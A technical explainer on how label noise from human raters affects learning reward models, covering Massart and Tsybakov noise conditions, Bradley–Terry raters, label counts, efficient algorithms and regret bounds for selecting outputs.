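Under the Bradley–Terry model, whether the Massart condition holds depends on which pairs the dataset contains. The label probability σ(Δ) varies smoothly and equals 1/2 when the reward gap Δ is zero, so for any γ > 0, it is within γ of 1/2 for all gaps close enough to zero. If the density of gaps at zero is positive, some pairs fall in that range and the condition fails. Hanneke and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, where the Massart condition excludes many natural distributions because it requires scores to stay away from zero.

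To find the Tsybakov exponent, first convert a distance in label probability into a reward gap:

|σ(Δ) − 1/2| ≤ t exactly when |Δ| ≤ log((1/2 + t) / (1/2 − t)).

The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so for small t the right-hand side is about 4t. The near-even pairs are therefore those with gaps between −4t and 4t, a range of width 8t. If the density of gaps at zero is g, this range contains a share of about 8gt of all pairs. This share is proportional to t, so the power α/(1−α) is 1 and α is 1/2.

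The density must be bounded for this to work, because otherwise the share could shrink more slowly than t. It must also be positive to rule out a larger α. With α = 2/3, for example, the share would have to shrink at least as fast as t², but a share proportional to t exceeds any constant times t² when t is small enough.

If the gaps follow a standard normal distribution, g is 0.40 and the share is about 3.2t. The exact shares are close to this:

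| Label probability between | Reward gap between | Share of pairs |
|:---|:---|---:|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.41 and 0.41 | 31% |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | −0.20 and 0.20 | 16% |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | −0.04 and 0.04 | 3.2% |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | −0.004 and 0.004 | 0.32% |

Better raters lower the constant but do not change the exponent. If an expert's errors are half as large, the label probability is σ(2Δ), and the share of pairs between 0.45 and 0.55 falls from 16% to 8%. If raters instead reverse 10% of their choices through carelessness, every label probability moves 20% closer to 1/2, and the share rises from 16% to 20%. In both cases, the share of pairs within t of 1/2 shrinks in proportion to t, so α remains 1/2.

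The choice of pairs can change the exponent α. If a developer selects pairs so that the density of gaps falls to zero in proportion to |Δ|, the share of near-even pairs shrinks like t² and α rises to 2/3. If many pairs are near-duplicates and the density grows like 1/√|Δ| as the gap approaches zero, the share shrinks like √t and α drops to 1/3.

A dataset in which every gap is at least 1 satisfies the Massart condition with γ = σ(1) − 1/2 = 0.23, or 0.18 with 10% careless reversals. Such a dataset is hard to collect from people because a developer can't observe the true gaps. Discarding pairs that raters call nearly equal leaves fewer close pairs, but the Massart condition still fails. Suppose a developer keeps a pair only if the rater perceives a gap larger than 1. When the true gap is zero, a rater with logistic errors perceives a gap larger than 1 in one direction or the other 54% of the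 time. More than half of the even pairs therefore stay in the dataset, and their labels are equally likely to go either way.

### The same exponent in different notation

Papers use several scales for the Tsybakov exponent. *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* (2020), a survey, writes the power of t as q, so q = α/(1−α) and α = q/(1+q), and the Massart case is q = ∞. It also measures closeness by |2p(x) − 1| instead of |p(x) − 1/2|, but this changes only the constant. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* uses α for an exponent that runs from 0 to infinity. For Huang and colleagues, α runs from 0 to 1, with α = 1 as the Massart case. An exponent of 1 can therefore mean either that there are no near-even cases or, if it is the power of t, the Bradley–Terry case, which is α = 1/2 on the 0-to-1 scale.

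Huang and colleagues also state the condition without mentioning label probabilities. For every classifier the learner may choose,

sign error ≤ c · (excess error)^α,

where c is a constant. Hanneke and colleagues call this the Bernstein class condition and describe it as a generalization of the Tsybakov condition. It is the more useful form for someone checking a reward model, because it limits how many wrong signs a small excess error can hide.

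In the Bradley–Terry example with standard normal gaps, mistakes on the most even pairs add the least to the excess error. A classifier that is wrong on exactly the pairs where p(x) is within t of 1/2 has a sign error of about 3.2t. Each mistake adds 2|p(x) − 1/2| to the excess error, which averages t over these pairs, so the excess error is about 3.2t². The sign error can therefore be as large as √(3.2 × excess error), so an excess error of 1% allows a sign error of up to 18%.

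If every gap is at least 1, each mistake adds at least 0.46 to the excess error, so the same excess error of 1% allows a sign error of at most 2.2%. The exponent also determines how quickly the excess error falls as labels are added, which the next section covers.

### When the boundary stays in place

None of this matters if the recorded labels change sides in the wrong place. To see when they do, let η(x) be the chance that a careful rater would give case x the positive label, and suppose that flips come on top of this. If raters flip both labels with the same probability ρ(x), the label probability satisfies

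p(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (η(x) − 1/2).

When symmetric flips have a probability below one half, the two sides of the equation have the same sign, so the boundary stays where it is even if the flip rate varies from pair to pair. In the table of two raters above, even the second rater, who errs most on the clearest pairs, gives labels with the correct boundary.

The noise may still change the ranking of classifiers below the best one. Under uniform noise, as Diochnos explains, a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean labels also disagrees less with recorded ones, on average. This fails when flip rates vary. The earlier classifier that was wrong on 10% of cases, all close calls, had an excess error of only 1%. Another that is wrong on 3% of cases, all clear ones with a flip rate of 5%, has an excess error of 2.7%. The first classifier therefore scores better on the recorded labels,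 despite being wrong more than three times as often. A developer may also prefer it because its mistakes are all on close calls.

The boundary can move when the flip rate depends on the label, as it did for the raters whose slips were more common in one direction. The general formula is

p(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x)) · η(x) + ρ₋(x) · (1 − η(x)),

where ρ₊ is the chance that a rater who means to give a positive label records a negative one, and ρ₋ is the chance of the reverse.

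Raters who mark doubtful outputs unsafe are a case in point. Suppose they judge single outputs, "safe" is the positive label, and their impressions follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so η = σ(Δ). Whenever an output is less than 1 point above the threshold, 40% of the raters who thought it safe mark it unsafe to be cautious. Nobody changes a label in the other direction. The chance of a "safe" label is then 0.6σ(Δ) below Δ = 1 and σ(Δ) from there on:

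| Distance above the threshold (Δ) | Raters who think it safe | Raters who mark it safe |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 27% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |

Most raters mark every output below Δ = 1 unsafe, which moves the boundary up by one point. If the distances follow a standard normal distribution, 34% of all outputs lie between the two boundaries. These outputs are safe by the true scores, but their majority label is "unsafe". Their flip rate relative to the clean label is above one half, so more labels from the same raters won't correct the majority label.

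A developer who knew the 40% figure could undo the shift. Menon and colleagues derive the cut-off for any given η. Here, accepting outputs that more than 30% of raters mark safe restores the true threshold. Estimating the 40% figure is harder, since the labels alone don't show which raters had second thoughts. The shift may also be intentional. If the instructions tell raters to reject anything doubtful, the developer asked for the higher boundary, and these labels are not noise.

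Symmetric flips keep an output's approval rate on the correct side of one half, but they can move it across other thresholds. Suppose a developer wants to release only outputs that at least 80% of careful raters would approve. Output A would get 78% approval, and raters record their verdicts on it without error. Output B would get 85%, but its confusing layout makes raters flip 30% of their labels, which lowers its recorded approval to 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 64%. Both recorded rates stay above one half, but A's is higher even though only B meets the 80% standard.

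### When the ranking survives

The last example is also a ranking failure, and ranking matters whenever a developer uses a reward model to choose among several acceptable outputs. Menon and colleagues show that boundary-consistent noise prevents such reversals. Their full definition has three conditions:

1. The scores that determine the flip rates put cases in the same order as η does.
2. For each label, the flip rate does not fall as the score rises towards the boundary and does not rise beyond it.
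3. The flip rate of positive labels minus the flip rate of negative labels does not increase with the score.

The two flip rates must also add up to less than 1 for every case. If all these conditions hold, then η(x) < η(x′) implies p(x) < p(x′), so a case that a larger share of careful raters would approve also gets a larger share of approvals in the recorded labels.

The second condition rules out noise that keeps rising with quality. In one of Menon and colleagues' counterexamples, the flip rate is η/2. An output that 75% of careful raters would approve gets 56% approval in the recorded labels, while an output that all of them would approve gets only 50%.

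The third condition holds whenever both labels have the same flip rate, but can fail otherwise. The cautious raters above satisfy it because their flip rate for "safe" labels is 40% up to Δ = 1 and zero afterwards, so it never increases with the score. Their recorded labels still rank outputs correctly, although the boundary is in the wrong place. If the raters are instead cautious only within 1 point of the threshold on either side, and record their impressions faithfully when an output is clearly bad, the condition fails. This behavior seems more reasonable, but the flip rate for "safe" labels now jumps from zero to 40% at Δ = −1. An output at −1.1 gets a "safe" label 25% of the time, while a better one at −0.9 gets it only 17% of the time.

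Correct ordering of the label probabilities doesn't yet guarantee that a model trained on them ranks well. For this, Menon and colleagues prove a bound on ranking error, measured by how often a randomly chosen negative case scores higher than a randomly chosen positive one. The excess ranking error on clean labels is at most the excess on recorded labels times

1 / (1 − 2ρ_max),

with an adjustment if the noise changes the overall share of positive labels. Here ρ_max is the largest average of the two flip rates for any case. With 10% uniform noise the factor is 1.25. With noise that reaches 45% at the boundary it is 10, and it grows without limit as the peak approaches one half.

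For the Bradley–Terry model, these results therefore depend on how σ(Δ) is interpreted. If σ(Δ) describes real disagreement among careful raters and the only noise is 10% careless reversals, the factor is 1.25 and the whole ranking is preserved. If the same labels come from a strict ordering that raters report with errors, the flip rate approaches one half at the boundary and the bound becomes useless. The ordering result is also weaker in this second case because every η is 0 or 1, so the theorem's strict ordering only puts positive cases above negative ones.

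The labels themselves are no worse. For symmetric noise on a strict ordering, a direct argument gives a stronger result than the bound. Above the boundary, the label probability is 1 − ρ, which can't fall as the flip rate ρ declines with distance. Below the boundary, it is ρ, which can't fall as the case gets closer to the boundary. The label probability therefore never decreases as the reward gap grows. Under uniform noise it is constant on each side of the boundary, so the labels give no information about the order of cases on the same side.

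Menon and colleagues also tested their results in a simulation with 16 equally likely cases, for which η was 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1. They set the flip rate of the eighth case to 49% and gave all the others the same rate, between 10% and 40%. Both classification and ranking errors approached zero as the number of labels grew. But the eighth case has η = 1/2, so its labels stay evenly split at any flip rate, and the simulation effectively tested uniform noise.

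### The shape of the noise

Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, varied the location of the noise while holding the number of wrong labels fixed. They trained small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten overlapping classes and 100 training examples per class. Flips were most likely near the true class boundaries in one version and far from them in another. The networks tolerated uniform noise well up to a tipping point of 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Flips far from the boundaries did the most harm, reducing accuracy considerably even when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

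According to Oyen and colleagues, the most harmful label flips are on the cases where the true class is most likely relative to the next most likely class. These wrong labels create new decision boundaries in regions where the correct label was previously clear. The paper's abstract warns of noise that "targets decision boundaries", which is easy to misread as noise near the existing boundaries.

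This is consistent with the result that symmetric flips below one half leave the boundary in place, because the local flip rate can be much higher than the 10% average. If all the flips fall on 15% of the cases, two thirds of the labels there are wrong, and even the best classifier for the recorded labels gets those cases wrong. If careful raters are unanimous on those cases, overall accuracy against their labels falls by 15 percentage points. If they split 55 to 45, choosing the less common label lowers expected accuracy on those cases by only 10 points, so overall accuracy falls by 1.5 points. With few examples per class, a network can also learn a wrong label in a region where the true flip rate is below one half.

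The effect was smaller on real images. Oyen and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in two standard image collections and trained an ordinary network on each. In the ten-class collection, accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower when flips were concentrated far from class boundaries than when they depended only on the class. In the hundred-class collection, it was 3 to 4 points lower. At 40% noise, the difference in the hundred-class collection grew to 5 to 8 points, but in one of the three comparisons on the ten-class collection, accuracy was slightly higher with flips far from the boundaries. They reported no image experiment with flips concentrated near the boundary, where raters of AI outputs make most of their mistakes.

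## How many labels are needed to learn the boundary

When flips are symmetric and flip rates stay below one half, the recorded labels have the correct boundary, so a learner with enough labels can find it. The number needed depends mainly on how common close calls are and on what the learner can assume about the raters.

### Why close calls slow learning

Suppose a learner has to choose between the best possible classifier and a rival with excess error e. The learner collects n labels and counts how often each classifier disagrees with them. Only the cases on which the two classifiers differ affect the comparison. Call their share D. On average the rival has en more disagreements, but chance typically shifts this difference by about √(Dn). The better classifier stands out once en exceeds √(Dn), or

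n > D / e².

If e is 1% and the labels contain no noise, the rival is wrong on exactly 1% of cases, so D is 0.01 and about 100 labels are enough. If every label probability is instead 0.495 or 0.505, a wrong answer raises the chance of error on that case by only 0.01. The rival can then be wrong on every case and still have an excess error of 1%, so D is 1 and the learner needs about 10,000 labels.

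Under the Massart condition, each wrong case adds at least 2γ to the excess error, so D is at most e/(2γ). Under the Tsybakov condition, D is at most a constant times e^α. The number of labels needed is about D/e², which gives about 1/(2γe) under Massart and 1/e^(2−α) under Tsybakov, compared with 1/e² without either condition.

### Learning rates for a whole class of classifiers

A learner usually has to rule out many competing classifiers, and the more flexible the classifiers are, the more likely one of them is to fit the noise by luck. Learning theorists measure flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of cases that the available classifiers can label in all 2^d possible ways. A quality threshold has d = 1 because it can accept or reject any single output but can't accept the worse of two outputs while rejecting the better one. A reward model that scores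 outputs by a weighted sum of 1,000 fixed features has d = 1,000 when it classifies pairs. Also training the network that computes the features makes d larger.

The number of labels grows in proportion to d. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the counts are:

| Condition | Labels for excess error e | With d = 1,000 and e = 0.01 |
|:---|:---:|---:|
| None | d/e² | 10 million |
| Tsybakov, α = 1/2 | d/e^(2−α) | 1 million |
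| Massart, γ fixed | d/e | 100,000 |

Under the Massart condition, the count is d/(2γe) if we include only the most important constant, 1/(2γ). If raters flip at most 20% of labels on any case, γ is 0.3 and the count is about 170,000. If they flip up to 45% on some cases, γ is 0.05 and the count rises to 1 million, the same as under the Tsybakov condition in the table. *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) proves that no learner can guarantee a better rate, and that the condition stops helping once 2γ is smaller than about e, where the count is d/e² again.

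Massart and Nédélec also explain why the average flip rate is a poor guide to the number of labels needed. An earlier bound by Devroye and Lugosi uses only this average, and at 25% it requires about 0.25 × d/e², or 2.5 million labels in the example. But if every case has a flip rate of exactly 25%, the Massart rate gives only 200,000. They trace the difference to the worst cases for the older bound, in which label probabilities come arbitrarily close to one half. At the same average flip rate, learning the boundary can therefore take more than ten times as many labels when many of the wrong ones fall on close calls.

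### Closing the logarithmic gap

For the Tsybakov condition, the best upper and lower bounds differed for 20 years by a factor of about log(1/e^α). In the example with α = 1/2, this factor is only about 3. Hanneke and colleagues removed it in 2026 by proving that

(d + log(1/δ)) / e^(2−α)

labels are enough, apart from a constant that depends on the noise. Here δ is the chance that learning fails. Allowing a 1% chance of failure adds less than 7 to the 1,000 in the numerator.

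The older upper bound is for empirical risk minimization, which simply picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements on the training labels. Hanneke and colleagues apply this principle separately to regions with different amounts of noise. Their algorithm, MERIT, has to discover these regions without knowing the flip rates. It uses the fact that if two classifiers are both nearly the best but differ on many cases, most of those cases must be close calls. Otherwise, at least one of the two would have many more disagreements than the best classifier. The algorithm works as follows:

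1. Start with all cases as the current region. Keep only the classifiers whose number of disagreements there is close to the lowest.
2. Look for two remaining classifiers that differ on many cases. Move the cases on which they differ to a noisier region, and repeat with fresh data until no such pair is left.
3. Make the noisier region the current one and go back to step 1, now allowing label probabilities about half as far from one half.
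4. After the last round, find the best fit in each region. Return a single classifier that does almost as well as the best fit in every region.

The cases left behind in each round behave roughly as if they satisfied the Massart condition, so they need few labels. The noisiest region doesn't behave this way, but the Tsybakov condition keeps it small enough that learning slowly there does little harm. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, and a million labels with d = 1,000 take only four rounds.

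The result establishes how the number of labels grows, but developers can't yet use it to plan a dataset. The algorithm must be given the noise exponent and its constant in advance, and it searches through pairs of classifiers, which may take far too long. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can achieve the same rate. One step of their proof also assumes that, at α = 1/2, the number of labels is at least proportional to 12^24 × d, or roughly 10^26 × d.

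A logarithmic factor remains under the Massart condition. Massart and Nédélec prove that no learner can avoid a factor that grows like log(4γ²n/d) for linear classifiers, which draw the boundary where a weighted sum of features crosses a threshold. With γ = 0.3, d = 1,000 and e = 0.01, this factor is about 7. The newer result is consistent with this because its constant grows without limit as α approaches 1.

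### Getting the signs right takes more labels

Excess error gives little weight to mistakes on pairs whose outputs are nearly equal in quality. A developer who wants the reward model to prefer the better output in 99% of pairs needs a sign error of at most 0.01, which can take far more labels than an excess error of 0.01.

Under uniform noise the extra cost is small. With ε = 0.2, the excess error is 0.6 times the sign error, so the learner needs an excess error of 0.006. The Massart rate with 2γ = 0.6 then gives

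1,000 / (0.6 × 0.006) ≈ 280,000 labels.

Under the Tsybakov condition with α = 1/2, the sign error can be as large as the square root of the excess error, again leaving out constants. The learner must therefore reduce the excess error to 0.01² = 0.0001, which takes

1,000 / 0.0001^1.5 = 1 billion labels.

Suppose 1% of cases are close calls with a label probability of 0.49 or 0.51, and the rest are clear. Suppose also that the close calls fall into 1,000 groups, and that a classifier can label each group independently. Finding the majority label in one group takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 labels, so all the groups together take about 10 million. Because only 1% of cases are close calls, the dataset needs about a billion labels to include that many.

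A correctly specified Bradley–Terry fit avoids this problem. Suppose the true scores are a weighted sum of d features and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Training with log loss then estimates d weights, and the error in a typical predicted gap is of order √(d/n). The predicted sign is wrong only when this error is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction. If the density of gaps at zero is positive and bounded, the share of such pairs is also of order √(d/n). Setting √(d/n) to 0.01 gives

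1,000 / 0.01² = 10 million labels.

The Bradley–Terry model has the same exponent, α = 1/2, as the worst case that needs a billion labels. It needs a hundred times fewer labels because those on clear pairs also help estimate the weights, which determine the signs of the close pairs. In the example with 1,000 groups, labels on clear cases give no information about the close ones.

The same argument gives the excess error of the fit. Wrong signs affect a share of pairs of order √(d/n), and each adds an amount of about the same order, so the excess error is of order d/n. The fit therefore needs only about d/e labels, as few as under the Massart condition, even though its flip rates reach one half:

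| Raters | Labels for excess error 0.01 | Labels for sign error 0.01 |
|:---|---:|---:|
| Uniform noise, ε = 0.2 | 170,000 | 280,000 |
| Bradley–Terry, correctly specified fit | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Worst case for α = 1/2 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Menon and colleagues prove a general bound that allows a developer to infer clean performance from noisy labels. If flips are symmetric and ρ_max, the largest flip rate, is below one half, then for any classifier

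excess error on clean labels ≤ excess error on recorded labels / (1 − 2ρ_max).

Flips multiply each mistake's contribution to the excess error by 1 − 2ρ. If the clean labels follow a strict ordering, the excess error on clean labels is the sign error. An excess error of 0.006 on recorded labels then means the sign error is at most 0.01 when ρ_max is 20%, or 0.06 when it is 45%. The theorem applies however the developer trained the classifier, so ordinary log loss can bring both excess errors to zero with enough labels and a sufficiently flexible model.

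This bound from Menon and colleagues, like their ranking bound, fails for Bradley–Terry raters who report a strict ordering with errors. They also offer a second version, meant to help when only a few cases are very noisy. It is a weighted geometric mean of the first bound and a number based on the average of 1/(1 − 2ρ). For classification error this number is at least 1, so the second version gives a useful limit only where the first already does.

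We get a tighter bound by assuming the classifier is wrong on every pair with a flip rate above some cut-off and applying the first bound to the rest. With standard normal gaps and an excess error of 0.0001, a cut-off of 49.6% works well. About 1.3% of pairs lie above it. Below it, each mistake adds at least 0.008 to the excess error, so mistakes there affect at most 0.0001/0.008, or 1.25%, of all pairs. The sign error is therefore at most about 2.5%.

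### How much one label reveals

The Bradley–Terry count suggests that close pairs are useful for training despite their noise. Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about the reward gap by its Fisher information,

information = p′² / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the label probability and p′ is how fast it changes with the gap. The numerator is large when a small change in the gap has a large effect on raters' choices, and the denominator is the variance of the label. With n labels on pairs that have the same gap, the best estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n × information).

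Under the Bradley–Terry model, p′ equals p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). It is highest at a gap of zero, where labels are noisiest. Adding uniform noise of 0.1, for raters who reverse one choice in ten through carelessness, changes p to 0.1 + 0.8σ(Δ) and multiplies the slope by 0.8. This table shows how much information is left:

| Reward gap | Bradley–Terry noise only | With added uniform noise of 0.1 | Reduction |
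|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.115 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.045 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.011 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 89% |

To estimate a gap of zero with a standard error of 0.1, a developer needs 400 labels without the added noise and 625 with it. For a gap of 3, the numbers are about 2,200 and 9,100. Uniform noise increases the number of labels needed more for clear pairs because the information there comes from how rarely raters choose the worse output. At a gap of 3, Bradley–Terry raters choose the worse output in 5% of comparisons. Careless reversals raise that to 14%, and most of the extra choices are unrelated to the gap.

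A label can help estimate the size of the gap between two outputs and still be weak evidence of which output is better. At a gap of 0.1, raters choose the better output only 52.5% of the time, so it takes more than a thousand labels on that pair alone to determine which output is better. At a gap of 3, a single label is right 95% of the time, but a reward model that already predicts a large gap learns little from a label that confirms it. Labels on close pairs improve weights that the model also uses to score all other pairs, so discarding close pairs loses useful information.

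This measure also supplies the constant missing from the Bradley–Terry count. Suppose the features are independent standard normal variables, scaled so that the reward gaps are standard normal too. Averaged over all pairs, the information per label is then 0.207. A linear classifier's sign error is the angle between its weights and the true weights divided by π, which leads to

n ≈ d / (π² × sign error² × average information).

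A sign error of 0.01 requires about 5 million labels. With uniform noise of 0.1, the average information falls to about 0.124 and the number of labels needed rises to about 8 million, provided the fitted model accounts for the careless reversals.

### What efficient algorithms can achieve

The general rates assume the learner can find the best available classifier, however long it takes. Diochnos warns that empirical risk minimization can be computationally hard even for simple rules, such as requiring several features to be present at once. For linear classifiers, the difficulty depends on where the noise is.

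Learning the boundary is much harder under the Massart condition than under uniform noise. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Zarifis, 2025) studies linear classifiers when no case lies within a distance m of the boundary. With unlimited computing time, a learner can come within e of the lowest possible disagreement rate, which is the average flip rate. Efficient algorithms guarantee only a rate within e of the *largest* flip rate, and earlier work gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better in general.

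Under uniform noise, the average and largest flip rates are the same, so the guarantee for efficient algorithms is nearly the best possible. If raters flip 10% of labels everywhere, a classifier within 1 point of the guarantee disagrees with at most 11% of labels. If they flip 10% on average but 45% on the hardest cases, that limit rises to 46%, which is slightly better than guessing.

Efficient algorithms also seem to need more labels. With m = 0.1 and e = 0.01, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the comparison is:

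| Learner under Massart noise | Labels needed | With m = 0.1 and e = 0.01 |
|:---|:---:|---:|
| No limit on computing time | 1/(m²e) | 10,000 |
| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | 1/(m²e²) | 1 million |
| Previous best efficient algorithm | 1/(m⁴e³) | 10 billion |

The first row is for the stronger guarantee, so the efficient learners need more labels for a weaker one. The new algorithm needs about as many labels under Massart noise as the best efficient methods need under uniform noise. It improves on earlier work by weighting mistakes differently. A common convex loss for this problem weights mistakes by their distance from the boundary, so training tends to neglect close cases. At each step, Diakonikolas and Zarifis divide each mistake's loss by its distance from the current boundary, with a minimum divisor to keep the weights from becoming too large. The resulting loss is close to a simple count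 of mistakes but still convex, so it is easy to minimize.

Assumptions about the inputs can allow better guarantees. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), when the features are normally distributed, efficient algorithms can learn linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. If the boundary can lie anywhere, the best known algorithm takes time of order d^(log(1/e)), with an unspecified constant in the exponent, and a lower bound for a broad family of algorithms matches this. This matters for reward models because a linear classifier of pairs always has its boundary through the origin, while a category label with a quality threshold usually involves the harder case, where the boundary can lie anywhere.

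Asking raters to compare cases as well as categorize them may help. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* gives an efficient algorithm for boundaries that don't pass through the origin, under Massart noise and for a broad family of input distributions that includes normal ones. The algorithm chooses which cases to send to raters, who categorize them and also judge which of two cases is further to the positive side. By sorting cases with these noisy comparisons, it builds a small set whose labels are very likely correct and then infers other labels from that set. It outputs "I don't know" for cases whose labels it can't infer.

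Boundary-consistent noise is much easier to handle than general Massart noise, because the flip rate depends only on the reward gap. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and scores are linear in the features, the log loss is convex and standard methods minimize it efficiently. When the shape of the noise is unknown, Menon and colleagues recommend a variant of the Isotron algorithm, which alternates between adjusting the weights and fitting a curve from scores to label probabilities. It assumes only that the curve never decreases and never changes too sharply.

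This method provably finds the right classifier eventually if the flips are symmetric and the flip rate changes smoothly with the score. It doesn't need to know the flip rates or the distribution of the inputs. However, the guaranteed bound on the excess loss of its probability estimates shrinks slowly, like (d/n)^(1/3) for n labels. Reducing this bound to 0.01 with d = 1,000 takes about a billion labels, although the method may do better in practice.

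Noise near the boundary can be easier to learn from than uniform noise. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, study normally distributed inputs where one label is rare, for example when few outputs are unacceptable. Their method averages the features of all cases with the rarer label and uses that average as the direction of the boundary. A separate search then sets the threshold.

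Suppose 2% of outputs are unacceptable. If raters flip 10% of all labels at random, they mark 11.6% of outputs unacceptable, and 84% of those "unacceptable" labels are wrong. Most of the wrong labels are on typical, clearly acceptable outputs, which provide little information about the direction of the boundary. When the noise is concentrated near the boundary, the outputs that raters wrongly reject tend to be borderline. Their average still points towards the boundary, so the wrong labels help the learner find it.

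When the rare label's share is about as small as the target excess error e, the method of Mazumdar and colleagues needs about d/e labels, if d is large. The best known efficient method for uniform noise needs about d/e². With d = 1,000 and e = 0.01, that is 100,000 labels instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method allows the flip rate to reach one half at the boundary, as long as it falls towards zero further away, as it does under the Bradley–Terry model. The advantage is computational, because a learner with unlimited computing time would need only about d/e labels under uniform noise too.

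Mazumdar and colleagues suggest using careful raters' labels to find the approximate direction first and careless raters' labels to refine it. If a developer mixes both groups' labels, averaging still benefits from careful raters who err near the boundary. It loses this benefit if the careful raters never err, because the noise in the combined labels is then uniform. These results depend heavily on the inputs being normally distributed, which a reward model's features may not be. For other distributions, the average of the rare cases can point away from the true direction.

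## From label noise to the outputs a reward model selects

Sign error counts every wrong preference equally, but a developer who uses a reward model to pick answers cares how good the picked answers are. The usual measure is regret, the true reward lost by following the learned scores:

regret = average over prompts of [r(best output) − r(selected output)],

where the selected output is the one with the highest learned score. If the best answer to a prompt has a true score of 2.0 and the reward model picks one with a true score of 1.9, the regret on that prompt is 0.1.

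### Why confusing near-equal outputs costs little

Suppose a developer has two outputs per prompt and simply follows one rater's label. The expected loss on a prompt is the reward gap times the flip rate:

| Size of reward gap | Bradley–Terry flip rate | Expected loss | Expected loss with 20% uniform noise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
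| 2 | 11.9% | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 0.80 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, rater errors cause the largest average loss at a gap of about 1.3, where mistakes are still fairly common and the gap is large enough for them to matter. If the gaps follow a standard normal distribution, raters flip 32.5% of labels and the average loss is 0.19. Uniform noise with the same overall flip rate gives an average loss of 0.26.

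A trained reward model combines many labels, so its errors are smaller than those of a single label. Suppose the reward gaps between the top two outputs are spread evenly near zero, with 1% of prompts in each 0.01 interval, and the model's predicted gap is always off by 0.03 in favour of the worse output. The model then picks wrongly on 3% of prompts and loses 0.015 on each of them on average, so its regret, the average loss over all prompts, is 0.00045. Doubling the error would quadruple the regret, because the model would make twice as many mistakes and lose twice as much on each. Regret also depends on how many prompts have a close runner-up. If every prompt had a gap just under 0.03, the original error of 0.03 would make every choice wrong and the regret would be almost 0.03.

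### A bound that uses the margin of the best output

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, apply a Tsybakov-type condition to this problem. It concerns only comparisons that include the best output. For each alternative a′ and every t between 0 and 1/2,

share of prompts with P(best output preferred to a′) − 1/2 ≤ t is at most c · t^(α/(1−α)),

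where c is a constant and α is the noise exponent. Two mediocre outputs can be as close as they like.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap below t implies a label probability within t/4 of one half. The share of prompts with a gap below t is therefore at most c · (t/4)^(α/(1−α)). In one of the paper's examples, the chance of preferring the better of two outputs is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1, which gives α = 1/2 and c = 2, so at most 5% of prompts have a gap below 0.1.

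To bound the regret, Luo and colleagues pick a cut-off h and divide the prompts by the gap between the best output and the runner-up:

1. On prompts with a gap below h, they allow a loss of up to h. The margin condition limits the share of such prompts, so the total is at most of order h^(1/(1−α)).
2. On the other prompts, the model can pick wrongly only if its scores are off by at least about h. The share of prompts with such large errors is at most of order (squared error)/h². They charge each of these mistakes the largest possible reward.
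3. They choose the h that balances the two totals.

The squared error here is the squared difference between learned and true scores, added up over the outputs and averaged over prompts. The result is

regret ≤ constant × (squared error)^(1/(3−2α)).

Without the margin condition, the exponent is 1/3. Luo and colleagues also bound how often the model fails to pick the best output, with exponent α/(3−2α).

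Step 2 overcharges, though. A model prefers a worse output only if its errors on the two outputs add up to at least the true gap between them, so small errors can't cause a large loss. This alone limits regret to √2 times the root of the squared error, with no margin condition at all. The published theorem improves on that exponent, 1/2, only when α is above 1/2. Charging each mistake no more than the size of the error and keeping the margin condition gives an exponent of 1/(2−α), which is at least as good for every α. For a squared error of 0.001, with constants dropped, the limits are:

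| Noise exponent | Regret, published bound | Regret, tighter argument | Prompts with a wrong pick, published bound |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| No condition | 0.1 | 0.03 | 100% |
| α = 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 18% |
| α = 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 2% |
| α near 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

For Bradley–Terry raters and two outputs, α is usually 1/2. The model may then pick the second-best output on nearly a fifth of prompts and still lose very little. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (2020), which studies decisions such as choosing a route when travel times are uncertain, places a similar condition directly on the gap between the best and next-best decision. It finds the same exponent in well-behaved problems, for example when the inputs have a bounded density and expected costs are linear in them. Unlike the Tsybakov condition, this one allows exact ties, which is sensible because choosing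 either of two equally good outputs adds no regret.

Selecting outputs with a reward model is a plug-in method, the statistical term for estimating a quantity first and then choosing based on the estimate. Researchers once conjectured that plug-in methods generally learn more slowly than methods that minimize mistakes directly. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) disproved this in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* by constructing plug-in classifiers whose excess error falls faster than 1/n under a margin condition and smoothness assumptions.

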